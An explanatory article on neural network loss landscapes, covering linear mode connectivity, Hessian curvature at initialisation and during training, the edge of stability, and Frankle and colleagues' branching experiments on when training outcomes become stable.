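# The loss landscape at random initialisation and later in training, and what linear mode connectivity shows about early training

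## What a loss landscape is and how two solutions are compared

The loss landscape of a neural network is its loss as a function of all its weights. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does its task, and the weights are the network's adjustable numbers. With only two weights, you could draw the landscape as terrain, where each place on the map is one setting of the weights and the height there is the loss. Real networks have thousands to billions of weights, and the landscape has a horizontal direction for each one. Training starts at a random place and moves downhill.

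The shape of the loss landscape bears on two facts about training. Runs that start from different random weights end at different weights but perform about equally well, and a network already trained on a large general dataset usually learns a new task faster than one that starts from random weights. Much of the recent work goes back to *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, in which Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of copies of the same network. They found that if the copies are made after a short early stretch of training and then trained separately, the error does not rise along the straight line between their final weights.

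### Weights, loss and training

A network's weights, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point. LeNet, the small network for reading handwritten digits that Frankle and colleagues used, has 266,000 weights, so each setting of those weights is a point in a space of 266,000 dimensions. Their VGG-16, which sorts small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, has 14.7 million weights.

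Error is the share of examples that the network gets wrong. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over the examples. An untrained network that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the loss is about 4.6. Error changes in jumps, one example at a time, so it has no useful slope, and training lowers the loss instead. Loss can rise while error stays the same, for example when a network gives the same answers but becomes less sure of the correct ones.

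Gradient descent computes the gradient, the slope of the loss in every weight direction at once, and takes a small step against it:

W ← W − η∇L(W)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Calculating the slope over a whole dataset for each step takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample of examples, called a mini-batch. Frankle and colleagues trained ResNet-20, another CIFAR-10 classifier, for 63,000 steps on batches of 128 images, and cut the learning rate tenfold at steps 32,000 and 48,000. Most image training also alters each picture at random by flipping or cropping it, a practice called data augmentation.

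Two runs can start from identical weights and still diverge, because the images arrive in a different order with different crops. This run-to-run randomness is called SGD noise. To a first approximation, it grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025, *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*). A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some step during training.

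A neuron adds up many weighted inputs, so if the weights were too large or too small, the signal would grow or shrink too much over the layers. Common schemes for random initialisation therefore draw each weight from a distribution with mean zero and a variance that depends on the size of the layer (roughly, the more inputs, the smaller the weights). *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) uses a geometric consequence of this. Two separate draws for the same design have about the same variance in every layer, so they lie at about the same distance from the origin, on a sphere. Networks that then train with the same settings on the same data tend to stay on nearby spheres. Their directions have little in common, and in a space of so many dimensions two independent random directions are almost perpendicular. Halfway between two such points the weights partly cancel,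 and if they are fully independent the variance falls by half, so there is no reason to expect the midpoint of two good networks to be a good network.

Training can start from pre-trained weights instead of random ones. In pre-training, a network trains on a large general dataset, and in fine-tuning it continues from the resulting weights on a specific task. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) pre-trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and fine-tuned them on chest X-rays, clip art and quick sketches. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on the same tasks from random weights.

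### The straight line and the barrier

Suppose two training runs of the same architecture end at weights W₁ and W₂. The simplest way to ask how the two solutions lie relative to each other is to walk straight from one to the other and measure the error on the way. Every point on the walk is itself a complete network:

W(α) = αW₁ + (1−α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1

The barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error of the two endpoints:

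barrier(W₁, W₂) = max over α of E(W(α)) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

If both networks misclassify 8% of images and the worst network on the straight line between them misclassifies 30%, the barrier is 22 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues introduced the measure in this form, tried 30 evenly spaced values of α, and counted anything below 2 points as no barrier. This threshold is a convention that allows for measurement noise and matches the small rises earlier work had found along paths regarded as flat.

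Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) still use this definition in *BUMP*, with loss in place of error, and a mirror-image version for accuracy. They note that the peak usually falls near the midpoint. On the line between separately trained image classifiers whose neurons they had first reordered to match, they found that test accuracy rises slightly near each end before dropping in the middle. In their widest main setting, the gain averaged 0.18 percentage points about a tenth of the way along the line.

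Two networks can do the same thing even when the barrier between them is high. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares 1,225 pairs of small networks trained on a number-theory problem, each about 99% accurate. No pair passed the straight-line test, although an analysis of the functions themselves found them equivalent. The barrier, measured as 1 minus the lowest accuracy on the line, ranged from 0.18 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.56. This is nearly the same as the fall in accuracy, because the endpoints are almost perfect. One reason equivalent networks can fail the test is permutation symmetry. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. A single layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion orderings, each a different point in weight space.

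A mode is a well-trained solution. Two modes have mode connectivity if some path of low loss, straight or curved, joins them. They have linear mode connectivity if the straight line between them is such a path, meaning the barrier along it is near zero.

### A landscape with two weights

A model small enough to work out by hand shows the difference. Take the function w₁w₂x, two weights in a row with one input, and ask it to return 1 when x = 1. The loss is

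L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁w₂ − 1)²

Any pair of weights whose product is 1 solves the task perfectly, including (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The straight line between these two pairs passes through (0, 0), where the product is 0 and the loss is 1. Both endpoints have zero loss, so the barrier is 1, even though the two networks compute the same function.

The solutions (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) are joined by the curve w₁w₂ = 1, along which the loss is zero. At the midpoint of the straight line between them, (1.5, 0.75), w₁w₂ is 1.125 and the loss is 0.125², or about 0.016. Whether they count as linearly connected depends on how large an increase in loss one allows. The solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) lie on the same zero-loss curve but are clearly not linearly connected, because the loss at their midpoint, (5.5, 0.55), is about 4.1. That is about four times the highest loss on the line through the origin.

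The point that gradient descent reaches on this surface also depends on where it starts. From (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0.56, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 leads to (0.575, 0.575), where the loss is 0.45. Further steps lead to (1, 1). Starting from (−0.5, −0.5) leads to (−1, −1) instead.

The toy model leaves out several features of real networks. It has one training example, so there is no SGD noise and no test set. All its perfect solutions compute the same function, whereas separately trained ResNet-164 networks disagree on about 20% of the CIFAR-100 test images. Most importantly, it has only two weights, so every path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) must cross w₁ = 0, where the loss is 1. These two solutions therefore have no mode connectivity, whereas separately trained solutions in large networks can usually be connected by a path of low loss.

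### Curved paths between separately trained networks

Researchers long thought that separately trained networks ended up in separate low-loss regions, with higher loss everywhere between them. The straight-line test seemed to support this, since the loss usually rises along the straight line between two such networks. In 2018, two groups independently found other paths between them along which the loss stays low.

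Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained two networks from different random weights, fixed them as endpoints, and placed one movable point θ between them. The endpoints and θ define a path, either two straight segments with a bend at θ or a smooth Bezier curve:

φ(t) = (1−t)²W₁ + 2t(1−t)θ + t²W₂

They then trained θ alone. At each step, they picked a random position t on the path, computed the network's loss there, and moved θ to lower it. For networks with batch normalisation, which rescales signals using running averages of the data, they recomputed those averages at each point because the endpoints' averages do not apply elsewhere on the path. The table gives their test errors on CIFAR-10, in percent.

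| Network | Endpoints | Worst point, straight line | Worst point, one bend | Worst point, Bezier curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6.9–7.0 | 90.0 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-158 | 5.6–5.7 | 80.0 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 4.5–4.6 | 66.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 |

Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%, so VGG-16 does no better than chance in the middle of the line. It loses almost no accuracy along the Bezier curve, which is about one and a half times as long as the line. The result also held for a small language model, whose perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) rose from 79 to 616 on the straight line but only to 84 on the curve.

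Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from chemistry to find low-loss paths between trained networks. They placed a chain of intermediate networks along the straight line between two of them, then moved each one perpendicular to the chain to reduce its loss until it settled. They added more networks wherever the loss between neighbours was still high. For deep networks, the error along the final path rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100. The rise was larger for shallow, narrow networks. The highest training loss on the paths was also low enough that ordinary runs of the deep networks dropped below it only after 52% to 78% of their epochs, or passes through the data.

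In a plain network without batch normalisation, shrinking all the weights towards zero in the right proportions scales every output by the same factor and changes no answer. Two such networks can therefore always be connected by a path through the neighbourhood of the origin along which accuracy is preserved. Garipov and colleagues describe this trivial path and give two reasons why their curves are different. The first is that the loss climbs steeply on the trivial path and stays flat on theirs. The second is that the networks along their curves compute different functions. Averaging the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network 40% of the way along the curve works as well as averaging the two separately trained endpoints, which would not happen if every network on the curve computed the same function with different weights.

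Draxler and colleagues (2018) attribute such paths to spare capacity. In a tiny network with two hidden neurons, any direct swap of the neurons' roles disrupts the function along the way, but a third neuron can stand in for one of them while it changes. Spare capacity also helps in the two-weight model. Add a second pair of weights, so that the output is (w₁w₂ + v₁v₂)x, and set w₁ = w₂ = cos θ and v₁ = v₂ = sin θ. As θ goes from 0 to π, the w pair moves from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), while the v pair leaves zero and returns to it. Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the loss is zero throughout. The straight line between the two solutions still passes through the origin, where the loss is 1.

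In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021), Benton, Maddox and colleagues found that the low-loss paths between trained networks lie within multi-dimensional regions of low loss that connect many separately trained networks at once. Yao and colleagues have since connected separately trained image generators, and separately trained models that match images to text.

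But training would not necessarily follow a path just because the loss is flat along it. Di Carlo and colleagues measured the curvature along such paths using the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and found that the valley narrows steadily away from the endpoints. When they started a network partway along a path and ran SGD confined to that path, the network drifted back to the nearer end, in places even when this raised the loss. It drifted faster with small batches and large learning rates. So the early conclusion that minima form one connected valley of low loss was right, but it doesn't imply that a training run can move freely from one solution to another.

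### What "basin" means

If nearly any two good solutions are joined by a curved path of low loss, finding such a path doesn't help tell solutions apart. Checking the straight line between them does, which is the main reason it became the standard test. For the same reason, the word "basin" needs care. Neyshabur and colleagues complained that the literature often uses it loosely for any area of low loss. They proposed defining a basin as a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, where the loss is nearly constant inside and higher just outside.

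Recent papers still use "basin" in different senses. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) places two solutions in the same basin because a low-loss curve joins them, although the straight line between them crosses a high barrier. On the strict definition they are in different basins. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word for the region around a single language model in which random changes to the weights barely affect its benchmark scores. For comparing solutions, the useful definition of a basin is a low-loss region in which straight lines between solutions also stay at low loss, which is close to the strict definition. By that measure the curve w₁w₂ = 1 is not one basin, even though every point on it is a perfect solution.

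The straight-line comparison can also be used to test a network before it has finished training. Researchers copy the network at some step, train the copies to the end under different SGD noise, and measure the barrier between the results. The state at that step is stable if the barrier is near zero, and unstable otherwise. The same test can be applied to random and trained weights, which raises the questions of how the surrounding loss surface differs between the two and when in training the difference appears.

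## Curvature at random initialisation and after training begins

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one setting of the weights, and the Hessian describes how that slope changes nearby. For a network with n weights, the Hessian is an n × n table. The entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j. A small step d away from the current weights changes the loss by about

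g·d + ½ dᵀHd

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. The eigenvectors of H are n perpendicular directions in weight space, and the eigenvalue that goes with each is the curvature in that direction. A positive eigenvalue means that the loss bends upward, as at the bottom of a bowl, and a negative one means that it bends downward, as on a hilltop. Where the eigenvalue is near zero, the slope hardly changes. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, and the full list is the spectrum. Researchers can compute both at random weights and at any later checkpoint of the same run.

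### Where negative curvature comes from

A classifier turns an image into outputs z, one number per class, and the loss ℓ compares them with the right answer. Applying the chain rule twice splits the Hessian into a sum, with each part averaged over the training examples:

H = JᵀAJ + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ) ∇²zₖ

The first-derivative term, called the Gauss-Newton matrix, is JᵀAJ, where J holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights and A holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. It contributes (Jv)ᵀA(Jv) to the curvature in a direction v. This contribution can't be negative if the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are.

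The sum on the right, the error-weighted term, multiplies the curvature of each output by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. For cross-entropy this multiplier is pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the probability the network gives to class k and yₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. On the right class, the multiplier is about −0.9 for an untrained ten-class network and −0.01 for a network that is 99% sure of the right answer. The outputs can curve either way, so this term can be negative, and any negative curvature in the loss must come from it. Its multipliers shrink as the fit improves.

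In the two-weight model, with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², both terms are easy to compute. The eigenvectors at any point with w₁ = w₂ are the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). The table shows two steps of gradient descent from (0.5, 0.5) at a learning rate of 0.1, along with the origin and the solution (1, 1).

| Weights | Loss | First-derivative term along (1, 1) | Error-weighted term along (1, 1) | Eigenvalue along (1, 1) | Eigenvalue along (1, −1) |
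|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| (0.5, 0.5), start | 0.56 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| (0.652, 0.652), after two steps | 0.33 | 1.70 | −1.15 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| (1, 1), solution | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The origin is a saddle, where the loss falls along one diagonal and rises along the other. All of the curvature there comes from the term that contains the error. At the solution the error is zero, so only the first-derivative term is left, and its eigenvalues are 4 across the valley and 0 along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The negative eigenvalue is gone after two steps, although the loss is still more than half its starting value.

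Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019) proved a version of this for very wide networks in *The Asymptotic Spectrum of the Hessian of DNN Throughout Training*. The error-weighted term vanishes as the network converges, and until then it acts on almost entirely different directions from the first-derivative term. The proof covers the limit in which a linear approximation at the starting weights describes all of training. In that limit, the first-derivative term doesn't change under squared error, so the limit doesn't describe real networks, whose steep directions do change.

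The first-derivative term also explains why a network has only a few steep directions. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, compared the gradients of single outputs across images, both at random initialisation and after training. At both stages, the gradients of one class's output point in similar directions for different images, while the gradients of different classes' outputs are nearly perpendicular. Averaging over the images therefore leaves roughly one steep direction per class.

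### Spectra of large networks

ResNet-32, a CIFAR-10 classifier, has about 460,000 weights, so its Hessian H has more than 200 billion entries, too many to write out in practice. Researchers use Hessian-vector products instead. For any direction v, the product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v, and a program can compute it exactly without forming H.

Each multiplication by the Hessian H stretches a vector most along the direction of strongest curvature, so a random vector points that way after enough multiplications. *Taming Curvature* (2026) speeds this up during training by starting from the previous estimate instead of a random vector. In a four-layer transformer small enough for its Hessian to be computed exactly, the direction of strongest curvature usually turned by less than six degrees between successive measurements, so five multiplications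 starting from the previous estimate gave a better result than a fresh start did.

Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, estimated whole spectra of the Hessian H. They drew a random vector and applied H to it 90 times, keeping each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. This yields a 90 × 90 matrix whose eigenvalues and eigenvectors show roughly how much of the spectrum lies at each curvature. They averaged the result over several random vectors and smoothed it slightly. On a network with 15,910 weights, where they could also compute every eigenvalue exactly, the estimated and exact curves nearly coincided. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the computation for one random vector took about half as long as training the network.

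The first spectra came from much smaller networks. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed exact spectra for networks trained on 1,000 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on two clusters of points in the plane. After training, almost all eigenvalues were near zero, and a few were large and positive. Adding neurons only added eigenvalues near zero. Spreading out the points in each cluster, so that the clusters merged and were harder to separate, raised the large eigenvalues. A few small negative eigenvalues remained at the end of training.

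Ghorbani and colleagues then followed ResNet-32 from the start of training. Large negative eigenvalues dominate the spectrum at random initialisation but are gone after 400 steps, less than 1% of the run. For the rest of the run, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues lie close to zero. They saw the same early change on ImageNet, but there negative curvature does not become negligible. At the end of training, the negative eigenvalues of ResNet-18 add up to 0.434 in absolute value and the positive ones to 0.449. Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that negative curvature becomes negligible on small datasets because a network can fit them perfectly. This agrees with the decomposition, whose error-weighted term remains when the network still makes errors.

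The few large positive eigenvalues also depend on batch normalisation, and are much larger relative to the rest in networks without it. Ghorbani and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation to a network that lacked it moved these eigenvalues closer to the rest, and removing it made them stand out again.

The bulk near zero can be present at random initialisation, so it isn't in itself a sign of training. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) analysed networks with three layers of weights, using nearby networks whose Hessians have exact symmetries. As the layers get wider, nearly all eigenvalues at a random draw of the weights lie close to zero. The bulk persists when examples outnumber weights, so Arjevani disputes the common explanation that it arises because the first-derivative term can't have curvature in every direction when there are fewer examples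 than weights. Early in training, the spectrum therefore changes mostly at its edges, where the negative side shrinks and the positive side often grows. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) found that a small one-block transformer trained on MNIST had larger Hessian entries after training than at initialisation, with the same block of weights dominating both times.

### Whether learning happens in the steep directions

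If a few directions have nearly all the curvature, learning may also happen mostly along them. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient's squared length lies in the top k Hessian eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the share started small and rose close to 1 early in training. The subspace spanned by the top ten eigenvectors changed little from about step 100 until the measurements ended, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated within it. The subspace spanned by the next ten kept changing.

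They cautiously concluded that learning may take place in a tiny, slowly changing set of directions. To a first approximation, a small step along the steep part of the gradient lowers the loss almost as much as a step along the whole gradient. If learning took place only in those directions, an important part of the outcome would be settled after 100 steps or so, and the rest of training would be a search in about ten dimensions.

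Later experiments tested this by computing the steep directions at every step and either keeping only the part of the update that lies in them or removing that part. In *BSFA* (2025), the training loss stopped falling when updates were confined to the steep directions, but kept falling when updates used only the other directions. When the two parts were scaled separately after 4,000 steps, scaling the steep part mainly affected stability, and smaller steps in the steep directions made progress smoother. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same difference when several machines train separate copies of a model and average them from time to time. The loss stalled or diverged when training used only the steep part of each averaged update.

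The gradient can point mostly across a valley even when most of the remaining loss lies along its floor. Suppose the loss is L(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²), a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor, and the network is at x = 0.05, y = 1. The gradient is (5, 1), so 96% of its squared length points across the valley, yet 80% of the loss comes from y, the distance left along the floor. Mini-batch noise pushes the weights slightly up the walls at every step, and the steep part of each update mostly undoes that. Ghorbani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 with a quadratic model trained on noisy gradients. In their ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, the gradient was almost perpendicular to the direction towards the final weights. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) traces the failure of updates restricted to the steep directions to the same imbalance, a difference in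 stability between the steep and flat directions.

The steep directions still matter in practice. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) trained small CIFAR-10 networks from the start without any updates in the steep directions. Their accuracy often matched or beat that of ordinary SGD, but at larger learning rates training frequently diverged early. Gur-Ari and colleagues were right that the gradient soon settles into a few directions, but later evidence indicates that they were wrong about where the progress comes from. Most of it happens in the flat directions, about which the spectrum gives very little information.

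### Learning rate and sharpness

Sharpness limits the learning rate. Near the bottom of a bowl with curvature a, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηa, where η is the learning rate. With a = 20 and η = 0.09, the factor is −0.8, so the weights overshoot to the other side but end up closer to the bottom. With η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and each overshoot is bigger than the one before. The factor reaches −1 at a = 2/η, so gradient descent is locally stable only while the sharpness is below 2/η.

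The learning rate therefore affects which solutions a run can settle in. In the two-weight model, the sharpness at any perfect solution is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Both solutions compute the same function, but gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 can settle in the first and not the second.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at each step and so has no SGD noise. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it kept rising, apart from brief dips near the start. They call this rise progressive sharpening. In a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness rose to 200, which is 2/η. The weights then began to swing back and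 forth along the direction of highest curvature, a little further each time, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later.

The loss began to fall again, though unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. In another run, they trained at a learning rate of 2/200 until the sharpness reached its ceiling of 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new ceiling of 300. With a learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness below the ceiling throughout, the same small network took 3,700 steps to train, compared with 1,000 at a larger learning rate.

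They also simulated training a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with infinitely small steps. Its sharpness rose from 6.3 at initialisation to a peak of 2,227.6. To stay below the stability limit throughout training, gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.001, which would make training impractically slow. Sharpness rises less in wider networks, in shallower ones and on easier tasks.

Cohen and colleagues give part of the credit to Jastrzębski and colleagues, who in 2020 conjectured from experiments with ordinary SGD that the sharpness rises to a ceiling, and named the moment it gets there the "break-even point". Under SGD, larger learning rates and smaller batches keep the sharpness lower throughout the run, but it doesn't level off at a fixed value. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) describes progressive sharpening as an alignment in which, for most of the run, the direction that lowers the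 loss also raises the sharpness.

*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) narrows the claim that sharpness always rises. Lee and Lee trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 from the same starting weights with ten optimisers and learning rates across seven orders of magnitude, for 200,000 steps each. At low learning rates the sharpness fell below its starting value and the loss hardly moved. At intermediate rates the sharpness first fell and then rose. It settled at the edge of stability only at high rates, at a level that also depends on how the optimiser combines past gradients. Below that edge, the ten optimisers produced nearly the same curves after Lee and Lee adjusted each learning rate for how much the optimiser amplifies a steady gradient. A small convolutional network and a small vision transformer showed the same three stages with differently shaped curves. All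 the runs used batches of 4,096 images, and none used an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Lee and Lee credit Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) with extending the edge of stability to mini-batch training.

The loss surface can be steeper either at random initialisation or later in training. A network trained at a moderately high learning rate often ends in a steeper region than it started in, but how steep depends partly on the learning rate.

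One older result seems to conflict with the edge of stability, which predicts that large eigenvalues should grow when the learning rate is cut. When Ghorbani and colleagues cut the learning rate of ResNet-32 at step 40,000, its large eigenvalues shrank. The setups differ in several ways, and an effect described by Cohen and colleagues may explain the result. With cross-entropy, sharpness usually drops late in training, because the matrix A in the first-derivative term becomes small when the network is confident in its answers. The same might have happened to the ResNet-32 when it suddenly fit its data better at the lower learning rate, though nobody has shown that this is the reason.

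### Slices from the initial to the final weights

Curvature describes the loss only close to a point. A simple way to see further is to plot the loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its final ones. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe did this for a variety of networks in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2015) and found that the loss goes down along the line without any significant obstacle. This seemed to suggest that training is easier than people had feared.

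A smooth slice is weak evidence for that. Consider a bowl with its lowest loss, zero, at θ*, and a start at θ₀. A fraction α of the way along the line, the remaining distance is 1 − α times the original, so the loss is

L(α) = (1 − α)² L(θ₀)

This curve is the same however stretched the bowl is, so it doesn't show how long gradient descent takes to reach the bottom. If the curvature is 1 in every direction, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 gets there in one step. If one direction has curvature 1,000 and another 1, the learning rate must stay below 0.002, and the distance in the flat direction shrinks by at most 0.2% per step. Reducing it a hundredfold takes about 2,300 steps. The curve also doesn't show how hard its endpoint is to find, because training has to find that point before the curve can be drawn.

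Vlaar and Frankle tested the inference directly in *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021). They varied the data, the initialisation, the network design and the optimiser, and compared the slices with the test accuracy of the trained networks. The shape of the slice did not track test accuracy, and the presence or absence of a bump did not show whether training had gone well.

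### A pre-trained start with higher curvature

Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, offer a counterexample to the idea that pre-trained weights make fine-tuning easy because they are in a flatter region of the loss landscape than random ones. They took the 355-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gave it a new randomly initialised input layer that accepts image patches, and trained it to classify images. For comparison, they trained the same architecture from random weights.

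The pre-trained model learned faster and ended slightly better, with a test accuracy of 87.1% against 86.0% on CIFAR-10 and 60.4% against 58.0% on CIFAR-100. The gap was far larger when they replaced every label with a random one, so that the network could only memorise. The pre-trained model then fitted 93.9% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and the other 34.2%. Yet the pre-trained model started from much steeper ground:

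| Measure | Pre-trained GPT-2 | Random initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian (sum of all eigenvalues) | 305,404 | 20,785 |
| Spectral gap (usually the distance between the two largest eigenvalues) | 207,779 | 226 |
| Share of eigenvalues that are negative | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Participation ratio (lower means curvature concentrated in fewer directions) | 0.34 | 0.78 |

Luo and Shen interpret this as training starting near a high-loss saddle, which it escapes easily, and they add that most directions are still flat. The spectral gap is about two thirds the size of the trace, which suggests that one direction, or very few, account for most of the difference. They also plotted the loss over a plane containing the training direction and one random direction. The surface looked rugged around the randomly initialised model, and different but not smoother overall around the pre-trained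 one.

I would not put much weight on the exact numbers.

These results come from one network of each kind, and the language model had an untrained input layer and a task it had not been trained on. Fine-tuning a language model on more text, or an image model on more images, could look quite different. Still, one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that pre-trained weights always lie in flatter regions. It also shows that "flat" can mean flat in most directions or flat in all of them. The loss at a starting point can be gentle in nearly every direction and extremely steep in one or two, and random changes to the weights would mostly miss the steep ones.

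### Rescaling and distance

Curvature also depends on how a network divides its function among its weights, which weakens comparisons between networks. In the two-weight model, multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 moves the solution from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). The function stays the same, but the sharpness rises from 4 to about 200. The same rescaling works in many real networks, whose neurons pass on positive signals in proportion and block negative ones. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged.

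Batch normalisation also makes curvature hard to compare between networks. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that scaling up the weights before a normalised layer leaves that layer's activations unchanged but shrinks the gradients. Doubling those weights halves their gradient and quarters the curvature with respect to them, without making training any easier. The researchers therefore compared networks by the ratio of the largest Hessian eigenvalue to the K-th largest, where K is the number of classes, because a scale factor common to both cancels out.

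This problem may affect the GPT-2 comparison. Luo and Shen show that language pre-training leaves many unusually large weights, which the image-trained version lacks, so some of the fifteenfold difference in trace may reflect the scale of the weights and not how hard the loss surface is to optimise. Curvature measurements along a single run are less affected because the weights change gradually, but the scale of the weights can still drift.

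Even a perfectly scaled measure of curvature would be local, so it could not show whether the loss stays low between two solutions. The solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same Hessian eigenvalues, 4 and 0, but there is a loss barrier of 1 between them. The solutions (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) have sharpness 4 and 8.5, but the loss barely rises between them.

In a small experiment at the end of their 2016 paper, Sagun and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same random weights, one with full-batch gradient descent and one with SGD, and at each step measured the loss along the straight line between them. The loss stayed flat along the line even as the copies moved apart. When the two networks started from different random weights, the loss along the line also fell during training, but it was not as flat. Frankle and colleagues later made this comparison on larger networks, copying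 them at many steps of training instead of only at the start.

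## Branching experiments: when the outcome of training is settled

Branching a network at many different training steps can show when the result of a run stops depending on SGD noise. Frankle and colleagues introduced this design as instability analysis and applied it to full and pruned networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, describes the straight-line test as a standard tool for comparing runs that branch from one checkpoint.

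### The procedure

Frankle and colleagues treated every full network the same way:

1. Draw random weights W₀ and train them for k steps, which gives the checkpoint Wₖ.
2. Make two copies of Wₖ and train each to the final step T, with a different data order and different random crops and flips.
3. Measure the barrier between the two finished networks, using 30 evenly spaced points on the line.
4. Repeat with three random initialisations and three data orders for each, and average the nine barriers. If the average is below 2 percentage points, the network is stable at step k.

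For ResNet-20 with k = 2,000, the copies share 2,000 steps and then train separately for 61,000. If k = T, the copies are identical and the barrier is zero, so every network is stable by the end of training, and the interesting result is how early it becomes stable.

### When image classifiers become stable

At k = 0 the copies share only their random initial weights, which is not enough to keep them linearly connected in four of the five networks. In those four, the error on the line between the trained copies climbs to the level of random guessing, 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet. In LeNet, the small network for handwritten digits, the error along the line rises by less than a percentage point.

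The barrier shrinks as k grows, and all five networks become stable well before the end of training. The table gives the first stable point Frankle and colleagues found for each network, measured on test images.

| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | step 0 | 0% | untrained | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
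| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | about 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | about 55% | 24% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the barrier is nearly the same on training images as on test images. On ImageNet, it is slightly higher on training images. Measured on training images, ResNet-50 becomes stable later than epoch 18, and Inception-v3 doesn't become stable at any step that Frankle and colleagues tried. Because SGD minimises training loss rather than test error, the claim that the outcome is settled early is weaker for these two large networks than for the small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

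Frankle and colleagues tested whether the barrier shrinks only because copies that branch later have fewer steps in which to drift apart, rather than because the network has changed. They repeated the experiment on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, but gave every copy the full number of training steps after the split and restarted the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, which rules out the shorter training time as the cause on CIFAR-10. The researchers did not run this control on ImageNet.

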